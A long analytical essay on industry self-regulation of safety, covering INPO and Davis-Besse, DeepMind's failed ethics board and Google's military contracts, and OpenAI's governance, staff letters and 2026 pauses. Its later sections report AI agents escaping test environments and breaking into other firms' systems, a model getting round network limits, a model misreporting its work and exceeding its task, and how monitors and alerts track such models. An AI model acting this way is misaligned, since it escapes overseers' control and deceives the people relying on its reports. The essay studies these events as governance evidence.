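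The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits utilities' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and rules that focus on the largest risks. As a trade body, the institute has an interest in spreading the credit widely, but its explanation is probably close to the truth. INPO's clearest contribution seems to have been getting the attention of chief executives, which new equipment and fines had not reliably done.

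### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

For most of this period, a plant that ran smoothly was usually both safer and more profitable. In 2002, safety and profit conflicted at Davis-Besse, where a 1977 incident had foreshadowed Three Mile Island.

The cooling water in such reactors contains boric acid, which can eat through ordinary steel. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had dissolved a cavity about six inches deep in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick, which was not designed to withstand the pressure, still held back the water. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out, and the reactor's safety would have depended on its emergency systems.

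The industry already knew about the cracks. In 2001 the NRC had asked operators of vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, which for Davis-Besse meant an early shutdown. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made that decision largely to save the company money. Other clues included rust that kept clogging the filters of air monitors and acid deposits on the lid that staff had not fully cleaned off or investigated.

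The NRC's published indicators showed that Davis-Besse was performing well, and two decades of INPO visits had not prevented the damage. Inspectors can learn a lot about a plant's daily operation from its scrams, output and operators' conduct, but very little about a slow leak under a crust of acid. A good record can also make managers and inspectors less inclined to ask why a filter needs changing so often. Before the 1979 accident, plants had not shared what they knew, whereas the company running Davis-Besse received a warning and postponed the inspection because it would cost money.

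Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. INPO responded with its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), which tried to describe what managers should look for besides good numbers. The industry still made gains elsewhere, but Davis-Besse is a reason to distrust any claim that high grades from peers mean a low risk of catastrophe.

### Proposals for an INPO for AI

Like the utilities of 1979, AI companies could all face public anger after a disaster at any one of them. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager drew on nuclear power and aviation to advise two new AI industry groups and national regulators, and concluded that voluntary schemes can play an important part in making AI safer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use the comparison, found that those who write about domestic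 safety rules are fairly optimistic. They want to borrow, for example, the nuclear industry's incident reports and the duty to show that a risk stays below a set threshold.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes that the law require the few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual company that they own, as nuclear utilities own their insurer, NEIL. The insurer would then have a reason to inspect its members and pay for safety research. Trout doesn't expect the market to create such an insurer on its own. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

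In September 2026 David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, argued for peer review of AI companies in the Los Angeles Times piece *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*. He would begin with the big firms working in the United States, since a handful of them control most of the market. He thinks the evaluators that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants inside AI companies would do a similar job to INPO but lack the independence they need. In October, Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* used Rees's image to describe the largest AI firms as hostages of one another.

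The AI companies have discussed a different arrangement. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American stockbrokers pay for and a federal agency supervises. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body by September. Tests before release would catch some dangers, but INPO's teams look at how an organisation behaves. At an AI company, that would include what it does with a model before anyone outside sees it.

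Victor himself gives several reasons to doubt the comparison. AI companies compete fiercely, and few will lend key employees to inspect a rival or let inspectors leave with their secrets. Utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching one another. He also doubts that any AI incident so far is frightening enough to have the effect Three Mile Island had. Most seriously, he thinks the American government may have lost the ability to intervene credibly. Without the NRC's power to close Peach Bottom, Pate's letters might have gone on being ignored. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, likewise argues that self-regulation will not be enough to make companies decide in the public interest.

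There is also less agreement about what an AI inspector should look for. INPO's inspectors compared plants that did the same job with broadly similar machines, and they could see whether a reactor kept tripping. Utilities also tended to earn more when they ran their plants more safely. An AI developer that delays a model to investigate a remote danger may lose its lead and gain nothing. Its choice is closer to the one FirstEnergy faced in 2001 than to a decision to fix a faulty pump.

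INPO is now having trouble recruiting companies that have more in common with AI developers than with the old utilities. Camacho reports that, of nine firms in a federal programme to get new kinds of reactor running quickly, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, which OpenAI's Sam Altman supports, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC, meanwhile, was planning fewer inspections of existing plants, which its chairman justified by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

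## DeepMind and Google, where a safety board was promised

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly made an independent ethics board a condition of the sale. They also obtained a promise that Google would never use their technology for weapons. Neither arrangement lasted. People who feared dangerous AI tried to influence DeepMind in different roles. One invested in the company and joined its board, the founders bargained with Google, and employees later campaigned against Google's military contracts. Unlike INPO's visiting inspectors, they worked with the company for years.

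### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who helped set up the Cambridge centre on existential risk, was once sceptical about the dangers of AI. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he changed his mind after a four-hour conversation in March 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on the subject. Tallinn later invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups, including AI companies whose technology he considered a threat. He said he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". When a worried investor buys shares, an indifferent one cannot buy them and press for faster products. The worried investor also gets to know the founders and may get a vote on the board.

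Accounts of Tallinn's role at DeepMind differ. Semafor calls him an early financial supporter and board member. When someone wrote that he and the investor Peter Thiel had funded the company, Tallinn objected that his investment fund had missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the shares. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, from the British company register, lists him as a director for just over two years, from 23 December 2011 to 24 January 2014. His biography at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also calls him a former investor in DeepMind and a former director.

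By the time of the sale the board had six members: Tallinn, the three founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), a venture capitalist and another executive. All six stepped down on 24 January 2014, and three new directors, two of them lawyers, replaced them. Hassabis went on running DeepMind without being a director, so the legal board evidently no longer decided its direction. The sale ended Tallinn's influence as a director, and a sale is also how startup investors hope to get their money back. An investor who uses a board seat to restrain a company can expect to lose it once the company is valuable enough for a larger one to buy.

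It is hard to say what Tallinn changed while he was at DeepMind. The conditions attached to the sale were the most visible gain for safety in those years, and he may have encouraged the founders to ask for them. But Hassabis has said the founders themselves wanted to ensure safety in the negotiations, and Tallinn had only one vote in six and 1% of the shares, so he could not have forced them to do anything.

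Tallinn later offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and regularly met Dario Amodei, who then worked there, though he never invested. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start Anthropic, he got in touch immediately. He led the new company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He was glad that a company focused on safety would exist, but he said "this is proliferation", worried that another competitor might make all of them move faster. He did not take a board seat himself but argued for giving one to someone who shared his worries, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had paid for Esvelt's biosecurity work.

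By April 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". That spring the Future of Life Institute, which he had also co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded did not sign it. He complained of a "dissonance" between their private concern and their public reluctance to act on it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

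A missing signature is weak evidence of how a company works. Tallinn's stronger reason was that the leading companies were advancing so quickly that even conscientious ones could no longer keep AI under control. He still considered Anthropic by far the most careful, and said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, far earlier but had waited to deal with safety concerns. Such a delay is a change in practice that involves a real sacrifice. However, he had chosen to back people who were already worried, and they might have delayed the release whoever had funded them. By 2023 he wanted governments to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a new model, which in Baum's terms was a move from an intrinsic measure to an extrinsic one.

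Tallinn's plan also had a problem that would have remained even with better companies. A worried investor displaces an indifferent one only if the company could have raised the same sum elsewhere, but such a company does not need his money and has little reason to accept his conditions. If it could not have raised the sum elsewhere, he has more power over it, but he is also funding the growth of a technology he fears. Investors with more money can later dilute whatever influence he has. When Tallinn gave his verdict, Google had recently invested $300 million in Anthropic, more than twice the total of the round he had led.

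Later events partly support his worry about proliferation. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (August 2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tallinn had helped to start Anthropic. But Google was already trying to catch up with OpenAI in early 2023, so it would probably have hurried even without Anthropic.

### The ethics board and the talks about independence

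Google set up the promised ethics board, but DeepMind refused to disclose who sat on it. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, writes that the board held a single informal meeting in 2015 and that the company then effectively abandoned it. If he is right, the safeguard lasted about a year and produced no known decisions. A board with secret members can stop meeting without outsiders noticing or being able to ask the members why.

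In 2017 DeepMind opened a unit to study the ethical and social questions that AI raises, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an adviser. Such a unit can produce useful research, but it is a poor substitute for a body that can overrule DeepMind's owner.

The founders meanwhile tried to regain some independence from Google through a separate legal structure and a partly independent board. *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), reported that they had considered a structure used by nonprofit groups. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not agree. In April 2021 Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. He added that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives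 would review DeepMind's research and how Google applied it.

The founders lost most of their bargaining power when they sold. Before the sale, they could refuse Google's offer or go to another buyer. Afterwards, Google owned the company and paid for its research, and the founders' main threat was to leave. A buyer who promises a board gives up little unless the contract also specifies who appoints the members, what they can block and what happens if they never meet.

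Any remaining prospect of separation faded in April 2023. Alba and Love (2023) report in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to speed up its progress. Hassabis was put in charge of the merged unit, called Google DeepMind.

### What Hassabis says he learned

Hassabis gave his own account for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's book about him and DeepMind. He said the founders had wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's goodwill, but he came to think this was unrealistic. He told Mallaby that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the ...". He thought a safety charter was no better, because people who set firm limits years in advance will probably put them in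 the wrong places.

He therefore decided to put the effort into earning Google's trust, "leaning into Google rather than leaning out". Someone who has shared successes with the company's leaders will be included in the discussion when a safety problem arises, and can help decide what to do. He described the change as growing up, from idealist to realist, and hoped that he had kept his values. Baum would call this giving up on an extrinsic measure and relying on an intrinsic one.

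Hassabis's case is partly convincing, because a board that could only advise Google might have done no better than INPO did at Peach Bottom before the regulator stepped in. But he was generalising from a board that, by Kirsch's account, met once, and from an independent structure that Google never allowed. These were good evidence that such safeguards are hard to obtain from an owner, but neither tested whether a board with real powers would fail in a crisis.

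A person with a seat at the table faces the same crisis as a board member, but Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, argues that such a person is in a worse position to resist because he holds shares in the company, has friends among its leaders and does not have to explain himself to anyone. Turner also points out that Hassabis came to favor trust only after Google had refused the alternative. Hassabis may still be right, but he had a reason to think well of the only option he had left.

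Outsiders can't easily check what a trusted insider achieves. If Hassabis privately talks a colleague out of a reckless release, hardly anyone will know. Outsiders do see the releases that go ahead, so they may underrate him. They also can't tell a quiet success from a lack of influence.

The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would be an outside check on AI companies. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), it could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. The proposal is compatible with what he told Mallaby, since an outside body could revise its tests as the technology changed and would bind his rivals too. But he would have had no need to propose it if he believed that trust inside each company was enough. Three weeks later he handed over the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind, giving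 up the post of chief executive to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.

### Project Maven and the principles of 2018

Google's employees won restrictions that DeepMind's founders had failed to get. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, Google gave up that contract and published AI principles. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", it ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

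These were firm limits of the kind Hassabis later called unrealistic. They worked at first, and Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion defence contract that year. Few efforts to spread concern about dangerous technology have led a company to give up a chance at so much money.

In the same year the Future of Life Institute published a pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. More than 5,000 people have signed it. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its founders signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist.

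The restrictions in Google's principles lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 the company announced a revised version without the bans on weapons and surveillance, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. No disaster or court case forced the change. Google could rewrite the principles whenever it liked, and the employees who had won the policy had no say in later changes.

Hassabis defended the revision in an interview. He said companies needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and people could no longer take it for granted that democratic values would win. He insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm and that it still respected international law and human rights.

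The old text listed things that Google would not do, whereas the new one calls for weighing each case, so one can accept the geopolitical argument and still reject the claim that nothing changed. Turner objects that principles exist to stop people from talking themselves into something later. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, said in 2025 that he was very disappointed. He speculated that the company feared bad treatment from the American government if it refused to make weapons, though he had no inside information.

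### Alex Turner's account of the 2026 contract

Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, after Google agreed to supply AI for classified military work, and then published a long account of his attempts to prevent the deal. Press reports confirm several of the public events in it, but the rest is one participant's version. He decided not to quote private conversations without permission, and he warns readers that they cannot check his descriptions of them.

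Turner says the campaign began with a different contract. In January, federal officers working for the Department of Homeland Security shot and killed at least two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the department. At Dean's suggestion, he emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business to ask them to stop the sales, but none of them answered.

On 25 February Turner read that the Pentagon had given Anthropic until that Friday to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's AI for any lawful purpose, and Turner expected it to ask Google for the same terms. He was in Paris that day at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, so he asked the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a well-known campaigner against autonomous weapons, for a public statement. Russell told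 the closing session that the association would probably poll its members on whether to support Anthropic, if there was time. Turner says the poll never took place and no statement followed, although Google did not sign for another two months.

Inside the company, about 250 employees signed his petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal without such limits. The organisers had left out surveillance of people outside the United States to improve their chances. Turner regrets this because they gave up part of what they wanted before any negotiation started. Dean then signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, taking a public position while his employer stayed silent.

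The brief seems to have had some effect. On 18 March *The New York Times* reported that Google employees' signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company. Officials also remembered that Google had abandoned a military contract in 2018. The Maven protest was therefore still making the Pentagon wary of Google more than a year after the company had deleted the promises it made in response.

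Turner thought that staff pressure would fail unless it came with specific terms, so he used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal. It set two limits:

- Google's AI could not form part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless people had appropriate control over each attack.
- The military could not use it to turn bulk data into profiles of people whom nobody was already investigating.

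Under the proposal, the chief scientist would appoint seven senior employees to a panel that advised on contracts. Google's cloud business would hold two of the seats, and the panel could delay a deal by at most ten days. Pichai could overrule the panel, but a yearly report to all the company's AI staff would record that he had. Turner hoped this would keep Google from dropping the limits as quietly as it had dropped those of 2018.

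Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the panel, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to people who worked for them, who liked the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would never sign such a deal. In late April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, and within days the press reported that Google had signed.

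### What Google agreed to

The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It also states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google gets no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and it must help adjust the AI's safety settings when the government asks. Turner considers the wording on surveillance and weapons non-binding.

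Google calls the arrangement "a responsible approach to supporting national security" and says it provides access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms. Earlier in the year, on 11 February, the company had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that an internal ethics review had preceded the withdrawal. Turner accepts this as evidence that Google's reviews can stop a project, but objects that a contract for any lawful purpose gives reviewers nothing specific to examine.

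Turner also connects the contract to the risk of losing control of AI. Developers check for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He believes the military will run Google's models on isolated computers where, by default, nobody with the right training will read this reasoning. An AI with harmful aims would then have weak supervision and access to powerful people. Turner is guessing about the setup, and he hopes the military will learn to monitor the models itself. But the concern is reasonable, because a company cannot monitor a model on a network it has no access to.

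It is debatable whether the signatories of the 2018 pledge have broken it. The contract advises against autonomous weapons, and allowing a use is different from building a weapon. Turner replies that people who have agreed not to know how the military uses their work cannot claim to be keeping the pledge. He thinks they should explain why staying is consistent with it, openly abandon it, or resign.

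### Why the protest worked in 2018 but not in 2026

Google faced a harder choice in 2026. In January the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms allowing any lawful use. When Anthropic refused to remove its limits, the government declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other customers. OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. If Google had refused, it would have risked similar punishment, and the Pentagon would have bought AI from another company.

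Turner had counted on the scarcity of AI talent. He reasoned that Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few stars, and that Pichai could break up a large group by offering some of its members bonuses to stay. So his plan relied mainly on Dean, who was unusually hard to replace, and would fail if Dean declined to threaten to resign. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never made the threat. He may be right, but Pichai could also have heard the threat and signed anyway.

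Turner's campaign lasted about three months. It may have added to the Pentagon's hesitation, but it secured no binding limits. Afterwards he found he could no longer work at Google, and he left without another job. He knew of only one other person who resigned over the deal, a director of security for Google's Android software. Dean left in August to start a company with several colleagues. Google will invest in it, so he probably did not leave in protest.

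## OpenAI's safety teams, resignations and employee letters

Unlike DeepMind's ethics board, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor, and it did so in November 2023. He was back within five days, mainly because the staff threatened to leave. OpenAI employees who worry about catastrophic risk have since argued with managers, run pre-release tests, resigned in public and signed open letters.

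### A charter and a non-profit board

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge itself because advocacy alone would not be enough, which gave it a reason to race.

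In 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the cap was meant to remove the temptation to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous" for unlimited profit. In Baum's terms, the board's control and the cap were extrinsic measures.

OpenAI later gave up much of this. Willison (2026) compared the mission's wording year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In 2023 the mission was still to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the 2024 version is a single sentence that does not mention safety. Gioino (2026) links the change to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. When OpenAI completed that conversion in October 2025, it dropped the cap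 on returns, although the non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI's April 2026 principles leave out the promise to stop competing, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

A mission statement reveals little about daily work, and OpenAI's safety checks are much stricter in 2026 than they were in 2018. But the profit cap and the promise to stop competing were the commitments that would have required OpenAI to give up the most. No rival is known to have triggered the promise, and OpenAI would have decided for itself whether one had.

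### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. By 22 November Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

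How much Altman's dismissal had to do with safety is still unclear. A law firm hired to review it concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a former director, said two months later that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the explanations based on trust and safety overlap, because directors cannot judge precautions they have been misinformed about.

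The directors explained very little at the time, so employees had no safety argument to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

Belfield had argued that AI researchers have power over their employers because they are hard to replace. OpenAI's staff used this power more effectively than Google's protesters, but they used it to bring back an executive the board wanted to restrain. The episode also bears on Hassabis's doubt that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. OpenAI's directors did act, whether or not they were right, and their legal authority held. They failed because nearly all the people they needed to run the company were ready to leave.

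### The Superalignment team and its computing power

Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. This was an unusually definite commitment, because experiments on large models need scarce, expensive chips that could otherwise go to new products.

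OpenAI has never published figures showing that it kept the promise. In May 2024 Fortune magazine cited unnamed people who said that the team never received anything close to a fifth, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more.

Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike went to Anthropic.

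Leike's complaint about a lack of computing power would be moderate evidence on its own, since the head of any research group is likely to want more computers. It is stronger because it fits the accounts Fortune collected. Altman did not dispute the complaint and replied that the company had a lot more to do. Before the end of the month, the board created a Safety and Security Committee, which later gained the power to delay a release. Leike's departure probably hastened the committee's creation, but OpenAI had lost the two people best placed to argue for the team from inside.

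### "A Right to Warn"

Other former employees could not criticise OpenAI so freely. On the day of Leike's posts, Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, had refused to sign and expected to forfeit most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

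The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* followed on 4 June. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six did not give their names. They asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation
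- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had conceded the main point on disparagement before the letter appeared, so credit for that belongs to Kokotajlo, a few other former employees and the journalist who published the documents. The letter's other requests took longer. In September 2025 California passed a law protecting employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. The signatories had helped bring the subject to legislators' attention, though the law also covers much else.

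### Arguments inside the company

Most attempts to influence OpenAI never become public, which makes them hard to assess. One exception is a set of warnings about security. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said staff had begun complaining about security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The staff feared that foreign governments could easily learn about OpenAI's technology, partly because anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects. They raised this with top executives and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

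In August 2026, according to one of NDTV's sources, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure. The company says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. It may well have done more in the intervening years than those who complained knew, but this change, which was large enough for outsiders to hear about, came after its own AI agents caused a serious incident.

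### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day it had 1,134 signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

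Two years earlier, six people had been too worried to put their names to "A Right to Warn". This time senior executives signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. By a later count, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces a post in which Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all staff at the leading companies.

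The endorsement did not commit OpenAI to much. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that AI development may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world will need to slow it, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work. OpenAI could agree with all of this and still train its next model on schedule. The signatories had a reason to ask so little of individual companies, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead.

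Altman had also started to talk about slowing down. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he calls the July incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and says that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The staff letter may have given executives a respectable term for slowing down, but the incident seems to have done more to make Altman want one.

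### What set off the pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026 OpenAI halted some of its most valuable work three times and withheld a finished model. Two of these decisions concerned Astra, which OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra.

| Decision | Immediate cause | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training, after the July incident | Agents had broken into other companies' systems | Smaller runs resumed first; a large run restarted on 28 August |
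| Pause in Astra work that fell short of new security rules, 7 August | Astra might have reached a danger threshold set in advance | OpenAI released Astra in September, with limits on its hacking abilities |
| Pause in training and other work on the most capable models, September | A model in training had reached the internet | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, late September | The model did badly in internal safety tests | OpenAI went on refining the underlying model |

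The first pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the July incident and early evidence about Astra's abilities. Altman was already saying by 30 July that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, but the company didn't reach its conclusion about Astra until 6 August. OpenAI's later post, *Path to Astra* (2026), also places the two-week pause after the incident. The incident must therefore have started the pause, and the evidence about Astra probably helped to prolong the hold on the largest planned run.

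The second pause came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023 that sets out levels of dangerous ability and the precautions each requires. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It halted any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor for risky actions whenever Astra worked as an agent.

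This is the best evidence that a concern written down years earlier changed what OpenAI did, because Astra had played no part in the July break-in. OpenAI had also acted on such a concern in June 2025, when its models were approaching the framework's High level for biology. It strengthened its safeguards and testing before any known disaster had forced it to.

The framework is still self-governance, because OpenAI wrote the levels, decides when a model has reached one and judges whether the precautions are good enough. Since April 2025 the framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A Critical rating delayed Astra by weeks. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the release two days later.

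OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. This figure can't be compared directly with the company's earlier promise to the Superalignment team, which was a share of a different total, but OpenAI was now using a great deal of computing power for safety. It also admitted that its monitors had not previously covered every training run in which models used tools.

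The third pause followed another failure on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to work offline got round the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The procedure published in August required staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. This rule may not have covered the alert, but if it did, OpenAI broke the rule within five weeks of publishing it.

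OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws before lifting the suspension. The agents' success suggests that the extra checks were needed and that the controls introduced after the July incident had left serious gaps.

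### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty about its own work. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its assigned task without asking. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model that had reached the internet on 20 September was a different one.

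This is the clearest known case of OpenAI's safety staff affecting a product through their control of evaluations. A company can ignore a petition and lose only some goodwill, but it is much harder to launch a model after the company's own head of safety systems has said the model had failed. OpenAI gave up a launch it had already scheduled. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it still planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model.

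OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers do not want an assistant that lies about whether it has finished the job. The company has not published a score the model had to reach, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard a year earlier.

Safety results also depend on which tests the company runs. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date". In OpenAI's tests modelled on the July incident, an earlier model tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in its own simulations, Astra was more likely than the earlier model to carry out unauthorised attacks. Both results can be right because the situations differed, but a model can evidently pass its developer's tests and do worse on someone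 else's.

### Did the safety culture work, or did failures move the company?

One can read these months as evidence that OpenAI's safety culture worked, though late. Employees had written the Critical threshold when models were far weaker, and OpenAI applied it to a product it badly wanted to sell. Its monitors detected the September breach within minutes. Its safety staff tested GPT-6.1 Astra and concluded that it fell short, and the company listened to them.

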